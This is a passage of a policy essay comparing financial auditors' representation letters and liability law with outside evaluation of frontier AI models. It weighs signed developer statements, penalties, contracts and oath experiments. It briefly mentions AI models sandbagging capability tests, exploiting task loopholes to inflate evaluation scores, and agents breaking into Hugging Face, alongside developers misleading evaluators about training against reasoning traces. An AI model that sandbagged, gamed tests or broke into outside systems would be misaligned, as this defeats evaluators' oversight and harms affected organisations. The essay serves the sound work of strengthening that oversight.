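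The trial judge reduced the main part of the damages by 25% for AssetCo's own fault. He accepted that its directors were dishonest and its management lacked control, but thought the auditor more to blame because its failures were flagrant and concerned the work it was hired to do. AssetCo recovered nothing for the dividends it had paid, because the judge considered the directors' decisions to pay them so unreasonable that he treated them as the only effective cause of that loss.

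The trial judge ordered Grant Thornton to pay just over £22.36 million. On appeal, the court removed from the damages a fairly small loss caused by a director's misuse of company funds, and gave Grant Thornton credit for about £7.5 million that AssetCo had raised by selling shares while it still looked healthy. Grant Thornton then decided not to appeal further, according to AssetCo's solicitors, Mishcon de Reya (*Grant Thornton confirms it will not seek permission to appeal*, 2020).

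Grant Thornton had also tried to use the representation letters as a defence. It argued that because the company had deceived it, it could claim back whatever it had to pay, so the two claims cancelled out. Since it had admitted missing most of the fraud through negligence, it relied on one false statement, about under-reported tax, that it said it had missed without being negligent. The judge rejected this argument because an auditor who should have caught a fraud can't escape liability by finding one lie in the letter that a competent auditor might also have missed. He also found that the tax offence was part of the wider fraud that Grant Thornton should have detected, and that the offence hadn't caused the auditor's liability.

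This limits how much auditors can rely on the Barings case, in which the judge thought that a recklessly signed letter would have given Deloitte a complete defence. A false letter still helps an auditor who did competent work but was deceived. ICAEW advises that courts may look at the letter when deciding whether managers deliberately misled the auditors or the auditors ignored warning signs.

AssetCo did not overrule Kingston Cotton Mill. Grant Thornton admitted negligence, so nobody asked the judge how far a careful auditor may trust a manager who seems honest. The main change since 1896 is in what counts as reasonable care. An auditor who took a stock figure from a manager's certificate today would break ISA 580 and have trouble persuading a court that the work was careful.

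### Rulings since AssetCo

An auditor can be found negligent and still owe little in damages. The directors of the Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme, which sold shares in a supposed fine-wine business, declared that the company had £4.5 million in cash when its bank account held £6.50. In March 2026, the High Court found that the company's auditor, Crowe, had breached its duty in every audit year at issue. The liquidators had put their losses at more than £8 million, but the court awarded £101,965.95.

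Most of the claim failed on causation, as Hogan Lovells' *Causation, statutory architecture, and the limits of auditor liability* (2026) explains. The liquidators argued that Crowe should have resigned and given its reasons, that those reasons would have reached the shareholders, and that the shareholders would have acted in time to save the wine. The judge found this unrealistic. He valued the lost chance at £285,000 before deductions, then halved what remained because the company was also at fault.

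The court also refused to create a duty for auditors to warn shareholders directly, even though the directors were the alleged fraudsters. Auditing standards mention going to a higher authority, such as a shareholders' meeting, but the judge treated this as something an auditor may do in some circumstances. AssetCo had better evidence about what would have happened, because its rescue took place two years later and the people involved could testify that they would have acted sooner.

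A larger case could have clarified how the law treats auditors deceived by senior managers, but the parties settled after a long trial and before any judgment. The administrators of NMC Health, a hospital group that collapsed in 2020 with billions in undisclosed debt, had sued EY for more than £2 billion and accepted £105.5 million, about 5% of the claim. EY did not admit liability, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* (2026). Bubb Humfryes's *NMC Health v EY* (2026) lists the questions the settlement left open, including how sophisticated a fraud must be before an auditor may be excused for missing it, and how much to reduce the damages when managers were actively fraudulent.

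He considers the settlement a solid result for EY and a sign that people thought EY's arguments had serious merit, though he adds that nobody will ever know whether those arguments were right. The low figure suggests that the administrators had doubts, but litigation costs may also have mattered. The administrators repaid about £48 million to the firm that had funded the case, plus a return of £22 million, which left roughly a third of the settlement before other costs.

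### Whether AI laws reach a private answer

The provisions in the table above concern financial reports or the people who audit company accounts, so none of them protects an AI evaluator. Three newer laws do penalise some false statements by AI developers.

| Law | Does it reach a private statement to an outside evaluator? | Is good faith a defence? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Probably, if the statement is about catastrophic risk or, for a large developer, compliance with its safety framework | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | $1 million per violation |
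| New York, RAISE Act | Doubtful under the 2025 bill; more likely under wording like California's | The 2025 bill covered only knowing falsehoods | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Not by itself; the fines cover answers to the Commission | No, if the developer was negligent | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they are following their published safety frameworks.

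The ban isn't limited to public statements, so on an ordinary reading it covers a signed letter to METR. It's harder to say whether each sentence in the letter is "about" catastrophic risk, which the act defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A statement that nobody has seen the model sandbag tests of bioweapons knowledge probably qualifies, but one about which checkpoint the evaluator tested may not. Halden's letter could deal with this by stating that Halden knows the evaluator will use each answer to assess catastrophic risk.

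SB 53 exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A research lead who sincerely vouches for reward code that nobody has searched might fail the reasonableness requirement. The company pays the fine, not the signatory, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

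The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents the act requires. That would cover a lie in a published safety protocol, but it would cover a private letter to an evaluator only if the letter concerned one of those documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a New York court reads the amended act like SB 53, it could apply to a private letter too.

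Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model under article 101 of the EU AI Act for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The fines cover negligence as well as intent, so a developer that didn't check its answer can be fined even if it believed the answer was true. A false answer to METR is outside article 101 unless the developer repeats it to the Commission. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a developer that answers the Commission's requests during such an evaluation should assume the fines apply.

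Article 99 of the same act goes further by allowing fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for companies that mislead a notified body, one of the organisations that check whether certain high-risk AI systems comply with the law. Notified bodies are often private firms, so European lawmakers have already accepted that a company can be fined for misleading a private assessor, but they have not applied this principle to evaluators of frontier models.

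In the United States, too, liability for a false claim depends partly on who the evaluator is. A developer that lies to a federal agency about a matter within the agency's authority can be guilty of a crime under a general law on false statements, which carries up to five years in prison. That law usually does not cover the same lie told to a nonprofit.

### What a contract can add

An evaluator can make the developer's statements part of their agreement without waiting for legislation. Buyers of companies routinely do this by asking the seller for warranties, which are contractual promises that certain facts are true. The seller is liable for a false warranty, even one it honestly believed, unless the contract provides otherwise. A phrase such as "to the best of our knowledge" removes much of that protection.

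English law on proving fraud is less helpful to an evaluator. In a 2026 case, the buyer of Johnson Matthey's health business complained that the seller had concealed how cheaply a competitor was offering to supply a major customer. The contract limited the seller's liability, so the buyer had to prove fraud or wilful misconduct. Haynes Boone's *Set Fraud Detection Goggles to High at Your Own Peril* (2026) explains that the seller must have known a warranty was false, had no belief in its truth, or been reckless about it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Aggregated knowledge and fraud* (2026), the court held that a buyer can't prove this by adding together what several people each knew, and that at least one person must have been consciously dishonest.

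The reasoning error at Anthropic shows how this rule could work at an AI company. Suppose an engineer at Halden knows that a grader can see the model's reasoning traces, but has never heard of the representation letter. The research lead signs the letter, which says that no grader can see them, and believes it. Between them, the two employees know enough to show that the statement is false, but Halden hasn't committed fraud because no single person has lied.

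The judge added that a dishonest individual need not know the exact wording of a warranty. It is enough that she understands that what she knows is relevant to it, or doesn't care what warranties the company gives. METR's practice of asking a developer to show staff the completed checklist could therefore matter legally, since an employee who has read a statement can't later claim that she didn't realise it concerned her work. The contract should also name the people whose knowledge counts as the company's, as agreements for the sale of companies often do. For Halden, these people should include the engineer who searched the reward code.

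Haynes Boone also reports that when a seller makes a disclosure to protect itself, courts have generally not accepted one that merely points to other documents, unless the contract allows it. An evaluator should insist on the same rule, so that Halden can't excuse a false statement by saying that the truth was somewhere in a million shared files.

The main weakness of a contract is the remedy. Someone who bought a company relying on a false warranty can claim the difference between the company's value as warranted and its actual value. METR buys nothing and accepts no payment, so it would struggle to show that a false answer had caused it to lose more than a few weeks of work. The agreement should instead require the developer to pay for a repeat evaluation and stop citing the old one, and should allow the evaluator to publish a correction. Most such agreements will probably be under American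 law, where English rulings are not binding, but the problem of small damages would be similar.

### What Anthropic's securities filing changes

In an amended S-1 filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the American public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or omission when it took effect. The company has no good-faith defence, but its directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably.

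This is a much greater risk for a developer than a $1 million fine under SB 53, because the damages depend on how much the investors lost. It also gives the developer's bankers and directors a reason to ask the questions METR asks. A bank that will have to prove it investigated a claim about the pace of AI research may want to see the figures behind that claim.

However, the filing doesn't turn METR into an auditor. Rule 13b2-2 protects accountants who audit or review financial statements for filing with the SEC. An Anthropic executive who misled the company's accountants about revenue could break the rule, but could mislead METR about reward code without breaking it. When the company files quarterly and annual reports, its chief executive and finance chief will have to certify them under sections 302 and 906. Those certificates concern reports to investors, so they won't cover a private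 letter to an evaluator either.

Securities law could still apply indirectly. If a developer deceived an evaluator and then cited the favourable results in its registration statement, the citation could mislead investors even if it quoted the evaluator accurately. So could a confident opinion that leaves out important doubts. The Supreme Court held in Omnicare (2015) that an honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would want.

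In August, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". If a company put a similar sentence in a registration statement, investors could sue over whether it should also have disclosed how close its private estimate was to two. An evaluator reading the risk report would want the same information but would have no comparable right to sue to help obtain it.

Securities lawyers may also make the public text less informative. Companies usually respond to this kind of liability by listing, in general terms, every risk they can think of. An investor learns little from a warning that AI research "may accelerate" if every AI company publishes the same one.

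### Could the evaluator be liable?

Nobody seems to have won damages from an AI evaluator for a mistaken report, and the audit cases suggest that doing so would be difficult. The developer itself might sue. After a scandal, Halden's new managers might argue, as AssetCo's did, that the evaluator should have discovered what their predecessors were hiding. In that case, the Court of Appeal could work out what Grant Thornton was responsible for because company law gives an audit a recognised purpose. An evaluation has only the purpose set out in its contract, so the contract should state who may rely on the report and for which decisions.

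Outsiders would have more trouble. In England and Hong Kong, an auditor owes its duty to the shareholders as a body. According to Hogan Lovells, one shareholder can claim a separate duty in Hong Kong only if the auditor knew of the particular transaction, knew that the information would reach that shareholder, and could expect the shareholder to rely on it. A hospital that bought Halden-4 after reading a public evaluation would probably fail a similar test. Even if it passed, it would have to show that a better evaluation would have changed the outcome, and an evaluator that can't block a release could reasonably argue that the model would have been released anyway.

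Under American securities law, investors can sue an outside expert over part of a company's registration statement if the company names the expert as having prepared or certified that part and the expert has consented. The expert can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably and believed what it wrote. An evaluator that relied on an unchecked checklist answer could find that hard to show, so it should be cautious about consenting.

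Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditors of frontier AI, provided that they follow established best practices and that the protection doesn't leave a liability gap. They also want an oversight body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Conditional protection seems right, because an evaluator that can never be liable has less reason to search the reward code, and one that might have to pay for a catastrophe would be unwise to take on any evaluation. But courts have hardly any established practices to apply yet. Until they do, a rule based on ISA 580 could remove protection from an evaluator that presents a developer's unverified statement as its own finding.

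By analogy with the Wine Enterprise ruling, a court probably wouldn't require an evaluator to warn the public if it found that Halden's executives had lied, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent the evaluator from doing so. The evaluator should therefore agree in advance that it may go to Halden's board, and to a named regulator if the board is involved or does nothing.

### Whether penalties would help

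The best reason to punish false statements is that some people who would sign a convenient lie won't risk prison for it. Weston Smith later said Sarbanes-Oxley was one of his main reasons for leaving HealthSouth and refusing to continue the fraud, according to The Observer's *Former HealthSouth whistleblower addresses ethics* (2014). A penalty also gives honest employees an argument against their managers. An engineer under pressure to confirm something she hasn't checked can point out that doing so might be a crime.

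Smith's story also supports the other side. He admitted that he certified a false report two weeks after the law took effect, so the threat of punishment didn't stop him that first time. He also said the conspirators kept going because they feared that stopping would expose what they had already done. Heavier penalties make that fear worse for anyone who has already lied.

For AI evaluation, I would worry more about deterring honest companies. When the SEC proposed its rule against misleading an auditor, some commenters warned that punishing negligence would discourage customers and suppliers from talking to auditors. The SEC replied that it had brought cases over negligent confirmations for years and did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes. That reply was fair for an industry in which companies can't avoid an audit, but an AI developer that dislikes the risk of answering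 METR can decline to take part.

Penalties could also discourage corrections. If Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure had exposed the company to a fine for negligence, its lawyers might have advised against rechecking it. METR would then have been left with a false answer.

The earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, can show how large this effect might be. The honest developer with thorough inquiry noticed 90% of its false claims and corrected 90% of those, which left a 2.1% chance that a signed claim was false. A penalty for knowing lies might raise the share it corrects to 95%, but if staff also became afraid to look and noticed only 50% of false claims, the chance would rise to 5.5%. The dishonest developer corrected only 10% of the false claims it noticed, which left a 9.2% chance. If the penalty raised that share to 60%, the chance would fall to 4.9%, or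 to 7.2% if the developer also looked less and noticed only half of its false claims. The same penalty could therefore reduce the reliability of an honest developer's letter even as it improves a dishonest developer's.

A law can reduce this problem by punishing people for not looking, as section 418 does by making directors vouch for the steps they took. An AI version would require Halden's signatories to state what they searched and whom they asked, and would make it an offence to give a knowingly or recklessly false account of the search. A false account would be easier to prove than knowledge of an obscure bug, because the proof would depend on whether the engineer ran the search.

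The same law should protect a developer that promptly corrects an honest mistake, and allow written exceptions such as Halden's list of accidentally exposed traces. While evaluations are voluntary, it should not punish a refusal to answer, provided that the evaluator may report the refusal. Otherwise, a cautious developer would be safest inviting no evaluator. If a legislature makes evaluations compulsory, it can penalise refusals as well, as section 501 does for people who fail to give an auditor information without delay.

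## Whether signing changes what people say

Auditing standards assume that a manager who has to sign a statement may take more care over it. Penalties for false statements would also do much less good if signing did not affect what people say. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered executives to swear to their companies' accounts, which provided a large real-world test. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments in which people could cheat for small sums.

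### The sworn statements of 2002

On 27 June 2002 the SEC told the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large American companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they couldn't. The deadline was 14 August for the 688 companies whose financial year matched the calendar year. Economists then ran event studies, which compare a share's return on the day of some news with the return expected from its past relationship to the market.

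Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, called certification a "non-event" for those 688 companies. Share prices did not react significantly when executives signed, or when the deadline passed for the few who hadn't. More than 95% of the companies signed in time, and the rest were in bankruptcy or already had well-publicised accounting problems. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". But HealthSouth's executives certified false accounts that August, and investors learned of the fraud only months later.

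Signing may have affected the executives even though share prices stayed flat. If every chief executive had spent July rechecking the books and found nothing wrong, investors who already trusted the books would have had no reason to pay more. The study measured what investors learned from the signatures, which was likely to be little because nearly every company provided them.

Other studies did find a stock market reaction. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports that certifying companies had positive abnormal returns on average, and interprets this as investors valuing the assurance. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 banking groups and estimated a total gain of 0.85% to 1%. On the day of certification, the gain was statistically significant only for banks that signed at least five days early.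 Gains were larger at banks whose assets are harder for outsiders to value. This fits the idea that a signature is more informative when readers can check less for themselves, as is the case for people reading about a frontier model. But the sample was small, and all 40 banks signed within the same two weeks, so other news about banks could have affected the result.

Share prices are also an indirect measure of honesty. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) examines the accounts themselves for signs of earnings management, the use of leeway in accounting rules to make profits look better. Companies that volunteered a certification were less likely to push their reported profits up. The paper suggests that compulsory certification may therefore have made other companies more credible. This doesn't follow, because executives with clean accounts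 have more reason to volunteer, and forcing the others to sign may not make them behave like the volunteers.

The effect of the signature is hard to separate from everything else that happened at the time. The SEC's order covered only companies with revenue above $1.2 billion, so a researcher might have compared companies just above that line with companies just below it. But Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July, and on 29 August the SEC extended certification to all listed companies, so the comparison group lasted nine weeks. The act also created the PCAOB, raised the penalties for fraud, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, and made companies report on their internal controls. If accounts improved after 2002, any of these changes could be the reason, and so could executives' fear after Enron. Hirtle found that analysts disagreed less about the banks'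 future earnings in the following year, but accepted that it is difficult to tell why certification might reduce uncertainty.

### Signing at the top of the form

An experiment can isolate the effect of signing by assigning people at random. In the best-known one, published in 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people cheat less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. They theorized that signing first reminds people of their ethics before they have a chance to lie.

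In the first laboratory experiment, 101 participants did a task, reported their earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form, and were paid according to what they wrote. They signed a declaration much like a representation letter, which said that "to the best of my knowledge and belief it is correct and complete". A second experiment had 60 participants. The third covered 13,488 customers of a car insurer who reported their mileage, and those who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 10% more than those who signed at the bottom. Governments spent time and effort putting the idea of signing first into practice.

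Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) then ran six studies with 5,794 participants and failed to find that signing first reduced dishonesty (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). All five of the original researchers co-wrote the paper. In one study, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total, with higher totals earning more lottery tickets. Honest reports would have averaged 13. Those who signed first reported 14.76 on average and the others 14.48, so both groups apparently cheated a little. The closest replication of the 2012 laboratory work, with 1,235 participants, also found no effect.

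Data Colada, a blog on research methods, concluded in a post written with a group of anonymous researchers that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, but could not tell from the file who it was. As many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were near-copies of the other half, in a different font. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, according to Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*.

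The dispute was about where people sign, so it doesn't show that signatures are useless. Management has to sign a representation letter near the end of the audit anyway, so it is more useful to compare signing with not signing. Kristal and colleagues mention two experiments in which signing at the bottom did no better than having no signature, but one is from the retracted paper. An unpublished experiment by the original researchers found less cheating among people who signed first than among people who saw no declaration. Kristal and colleagues reasonably declined to draw a conclusion from so little evidence.

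### Honesty oaths and their wording

There is better evidence on oaths, in which people promise to be honest before reporting something. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned a little money in an online sorting task and then reported their income. The researchers deducted 35% of the reported amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross, so participants could keep more by reporting less. They measured compliance as the share of real income that a participant reported.

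The preprint *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024) gives the wording and results for every oath. The table shows a few of them.

| What participants promised or acknowledged | Average compliance | Share who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To provide honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, sworn on their honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |
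| The same, with a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To provide honest information when reporting final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised compliance compared with no oath. The most successful one named the exact thing participants were about to report, while appeals to honour and trust did little. This seems to support asking a developer about particular graders and training stages instead of requesting a general assurance of good faith.

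However, the evidence that wording matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The oaths' effects differed overall, but once Zickfeld and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons, none of the other 20 was significantly better than the plain promise in the second row. The plain promise wasn't significantly better than no oath. Experts also guessed poorly which oaths would work best, which is a reason to test the wording of a letter instead of leaving it to a committee.

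The promise itself may not have caused all of the improvement. An oath stating that misreporting is forbidden also tells people the rule, and the researchers didn't test the same statement without the promise. Overall, ticking a box and retyping the oath had similar effects. For the oath about final income, however, compliance was 92.4% when people retyped it and 86.9% when they ticked a box, perhaps because retyping made them read it.

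Mazar and Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted paper, are among the study's more than 40 authors, but Zickfeld handled the data and analysis. Isabel Thielmann, another co-author, said in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that the results are difficult to generalise to real tax evasion.

Smaller studies mostly point the same way. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a small average reduction of about 0.13 standard deviations across several studies, though in one of them the oath made people more dishonest. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* is closer to a business setting. It offered future managers a truth-telling oath to sign before a game in which they could send another player false messages. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, although a difference that large could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test). The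 oath did more to prevent selfish lies than lies that benefited both players. That is slightly worrying for evaluations, because a false but reassuring answer can suit both a developer that wants to release its model and an evaluator that wants to finish on time.

### How auditors respond to what managers tell them

Experiments on representation letters themselves seem to be scarce. The nearest substitutes are studies of what managers tell auditors in other ways, one of which suggests that a firmly worded statement can do harm. *Auditors' response to management confidence and misstatement risk* (Aghazadeh and Joe, 2022) examined how auditors react to a manager's confidence. *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes* (Amble, 2015) described the experiment when it was new. The researchers gave 67 senior auditors an imaginary client that was either high-risk or low-risk, with explanations from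 a manager who was either "absolutely certain" or could only "suppose".

The manager's confidence made no difference at the low-risk client. At the high-risk client, where misplaced reliance could do the most damage, auditors who heard the confident manager relied on her explanations more, did fewer tests and chose less reliable ones. Joe suggests that auditors who try hard to ignore a manager's confidence end up thinking about it more. The result needs repeating because the study had 67 auditors in four groups, and on a real audit team colleagues would review these choices. Still, a signed letter is a very confident statement and could have a similar effect. An evaluator could guard against this by fixing its list of tests before it reads the developer's answers.

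The wording of the auditor's question may matter too. The American Accounting Association's *The Power of Words* describes a study of whether clients disclose more when an auditor asks about "questionable behavior" instead of fraud, or suggests that other people often raise concerns. According to its subtitle, such changes boost disclosure. If so, a letter full of legal warnings could discourage the admissions an evaluator most wants. It may be better to ask about "unexplained behaviour" in an early interview and leave the formal language for the letter.

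### What carries over to an AI developer

Participants in the cheating experiments knew how many puzzles they had solved and had only to decide whether to lie about it. Developers often don't know the answer to an evaluator's question. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure and Google's misapplied penalty were mistakes, and an oath to be honest wouldn't have corrected either. In terms of the earlier probability example, the experiments tested whether people correct a false claim they have noticed, and provide very little evidence about whether signing makes people notice more of them.

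The laboratory setting is also very different from a developer's. Participants in the six studies by Kristal and colleagues stood to gain $50 at most, while a frontier developer may stand to gain or lose billions of dollars on a release. Participants answered alone and faced no real punishment, whereas several departments draft a developer's answer, lawyers edit it, and the person who signs may have written none of it. The lawyers could make the signed version more accurate by asking for proof of each sentence, or less informative by cutting whatever the company can't prove. In the second case, an evaluator might learn more from an engineer's informal message than from the signed letter. The laboratory results can't show which effect is larger.

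No published trial appears to have compared signed with unsigned answers to an AI evaluator. There are too few companies to randomize by company, but an evaluator could randomly assign questions to be answered with or without a signature. Suppose four developers, the number in METR's early 2026 pilot, each answer 100 factual questions that their own records can settle, such as when staff first used a certain checkpoint, how many training stages had a grader that could see the reasoning traces, or who could change the monitoring code on 1 March.

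The evaluator would randomly divide the questions into four equal groups. In the first, an employee answers by ordinary message. In the second, she signs the answer. In the third, she states which records she searched and whom she asked, but doesn't sign. In the fourth, she signs and also describes her search. This would separate the effect of signing from the effect of having to describe a search, whereas the oath studies couldn't separate the effect of a promise from that of a reminder. Related questions should stay in the same group, because an engineer who searches the reward code to answer a question that requires a signature will also learn the answer to a related one that doesn't.

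Afterwards, staff who don't know which answers were signed would check all 400 against the records. They would count errors, vague answers, refusals and exceptions that the developer volunteered, and the developer would log the hours spent on each answer. If 20% of unsigned answers are wrong and signing halves that, 400 questions give the trial roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 10% of unsigned answers are wrong, the trial would need nearly 900 questions to have the same chance of detecting a halving. Both numbers would be higher if one careless employee gets many answers wrong.

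At two hours per check, 400 answers would take about 20 person-weeks, somewhat less than METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took. A developer could first run a pilot that takes less work, using its own sub-certificates. The developers should know that a trial is under way, though this will probably make everyone more careful and shrink the difference between the groups.

If describing the search reduces errors and signing adds nothing, an evaluator could stop arguing with lawyers over signatures and insist on the description. The trial would provide much less evidence about deliberate lies, because a company is unlikely to lie when it knows its own records can be used to check the answer.

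## What financial auditing has that model evaluation lacks

An AI evaluator could use the same wording as an auditor's representation letter and still learn less from it. The auditor reads the letter alongside accounting rules that define an error, replies from banks, and books that she has a legal right to see, and a regulator may later inspect her work. Evaluators of frontier models have only parts of this system, though there are proposals to supply most of what is missing.

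### Agreed definitions

When a finance director confirms the value of a company's inventory, accounting rules define that value as roughly the lower of what the inventory cost and what the company expects to get for it. Two auditors who visit the same warehouse should therefore reach similar figures. If Halden confirms that Halden-4 has no dangerous capability in cybersecurity, two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the statement is true, because they could define "dangerous capability" differently.

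Even the test result may depend on what counts as success. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the model at first appeared able to complete tasks of about 13 hours half the time. The estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes that exploited loopholes in the tasks.

The claim that reasoning traces were "not trained against" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an accident at OpenAI much like the one at Anthropic. During some of the training for recent OpenAI models, graders (models that score transcripts) could see the reasoning traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the scores. Whether OpenAI trained against those traces depends on whether any exposure to the grader counts,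 or only exposure that changed the reward.

Redwood also points out that rewarding a model's final answers can change its traces, and that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which may pass on traces that are hard to monitor. If the definition covered these indirect effects, few developers could honestly sign the statement.

Developers also lack common rules for reporting incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

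Auditors already have a general standard, the IAASB's ISAE 3000, for subjects other than past financial results, such as whether a company has complied with a particular law. It requires the assessor to request a written representation that the company has provided all the relevant information it knows of, and another confirming how the company measured the subject against the agreed criteria. As under ISA 580, these statements are necessary but never sufficient. An evaluator who wants a procedure for letters about reward code could therefore take most of it from ISAE 3000.

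But the assessor may accept the work only if suitable criteria exist. Under ISAE 3000, the criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers must have access to them. "Reliable" means that different assessors would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify, so "dangerous capability" probably wouldn't either unless someone specified a test and a threshold for it.

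A subject that nobody can measure consistently is unsuitable even for limited assurance, a weaker kind of report that ISAE 3000 allows. In such a report, the assessor states only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest a material error.

The assessor can still report on any part of the subject that has suitable criteria. She could check how many training episodes had a grader that received the text of a reasoning trace, even if nobody agrees on what counts as training against the traces. She and the company may also write criteria for a single engagement, provided that the result doesn't mislead readers. The IAASB considers it desirable for readers to accept such criteria. Their acceptance would give outsiders some protection against a definition that Halden chose because it was easy to meet.

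Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that there were no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Existing laws mostly required developers to have a safety policy, with few rules about what it had to achieve. An auditor can compare a company's conduct with its own policy, but this rewards companies for writing undemanding policies. Brundage and colleagues want criteria that also draw on law, international standards and expert advice. They acknowledge that companies will aim to meet the criteria instead of aiming for safety, and that standards usually take years to revise while AI abilities change in months. To address these problems, they propose fixing the goals and letting the methods change often.

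OpenAI has proposed that evaluation standards require reports to include the claim under test, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's best performance, and the checks for cheating and sandbagging. This would make results much easier to compare. But OpenAI explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, which depend the most on what developers say about reasoning traces.

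### Outsiders who can confirm a training run

A bank that confirms a balance is usually well informed and impartial. For a training run, the closest equivalent is the cloud company that rents chips to the developer.

A cloud company could confirm how many chips Halden rented and for how long. If Halden rented 50 million chip-hours and its declared work accounts for 46 million, the evaluator would want to know what happened to the other 4 million. Brundage and colleagues point out that a gap like this may mean the developer is misleading the auditor or doesn't understand its own activities well.

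The same reply would give almost no information about how Halden trained the model. Adding a penalty for suspicious reasoning traces takes very little extra computing power, so the bill would look the same with or without it. The cloud company may also be a large investor in the developer, and some developers own their data centres. A chip-hour confirmation is useful evidence against a large secret training run but very weak evidence for most items on METR's checklist.

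Other outsiders have narrower evidence. A contractor that supplies human raters could show the evaluator its instructions, to help test a claim that nobody rated reasoning traces on how acceptable they looked. Organisations harmed by an AI agent have their own records of what happened. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI worked with Hugging Face to understand the incident. In the statement quoted by Engadget, OpenAI said it was still notifying others its models had affected less seriously. An evaluator could write to all of them, but would need OpenAI's list of names, which would omit anyone OpenAI hadn't identified. An auditor has the same problem when a supplier's unpaid bills were never recorded in the company's books.

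Evaluators can get some of the missing evidence from logs and staff, though the developer controls the logs and employs the staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random and paying employees who expose hidden computing power. Such payments would be most useful against deliberate concealment that several people know about, but they might also attract false accusations.

### Access and oversight

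An outside evaluator often has to persuade a developer that an evaluation would be useful, while an auditor of a large company doesn't have to make the case for each year's audit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the Forum's members, frontier AI developers. They may use outsiders to confirm their own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise and extra staff, and they engage them "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

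There is a reasonable case for this, because the developer knows when a model is ready to test and which specialists the test needs. But the developer also judges how close the model is to a danger threshold, and the Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models that are far from one. A model that its developer badly underestimates could therefore receive only limited confirmation when it most needs scrutiny. The Forum also acknowledged in August 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that their results were hard to compare because technical standards were lacking.

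An assessor working under ISAE 3000 would still need an invitation from the company. The IAASB mentions legal powers of access mainly for public-sector auditors, and other assessors depend on an agreement. The assessor can ask the company to accept responsibility for providing all relevant information and unrestricted access to its people. If the proposed terms are so restrictive that she expects to disclaim a conclusion, she must decline the engagement unless the law requires her to accept it. METR could adopt that rule now, though it would sometimes have to give up an evaluation from which the public might have learned something.

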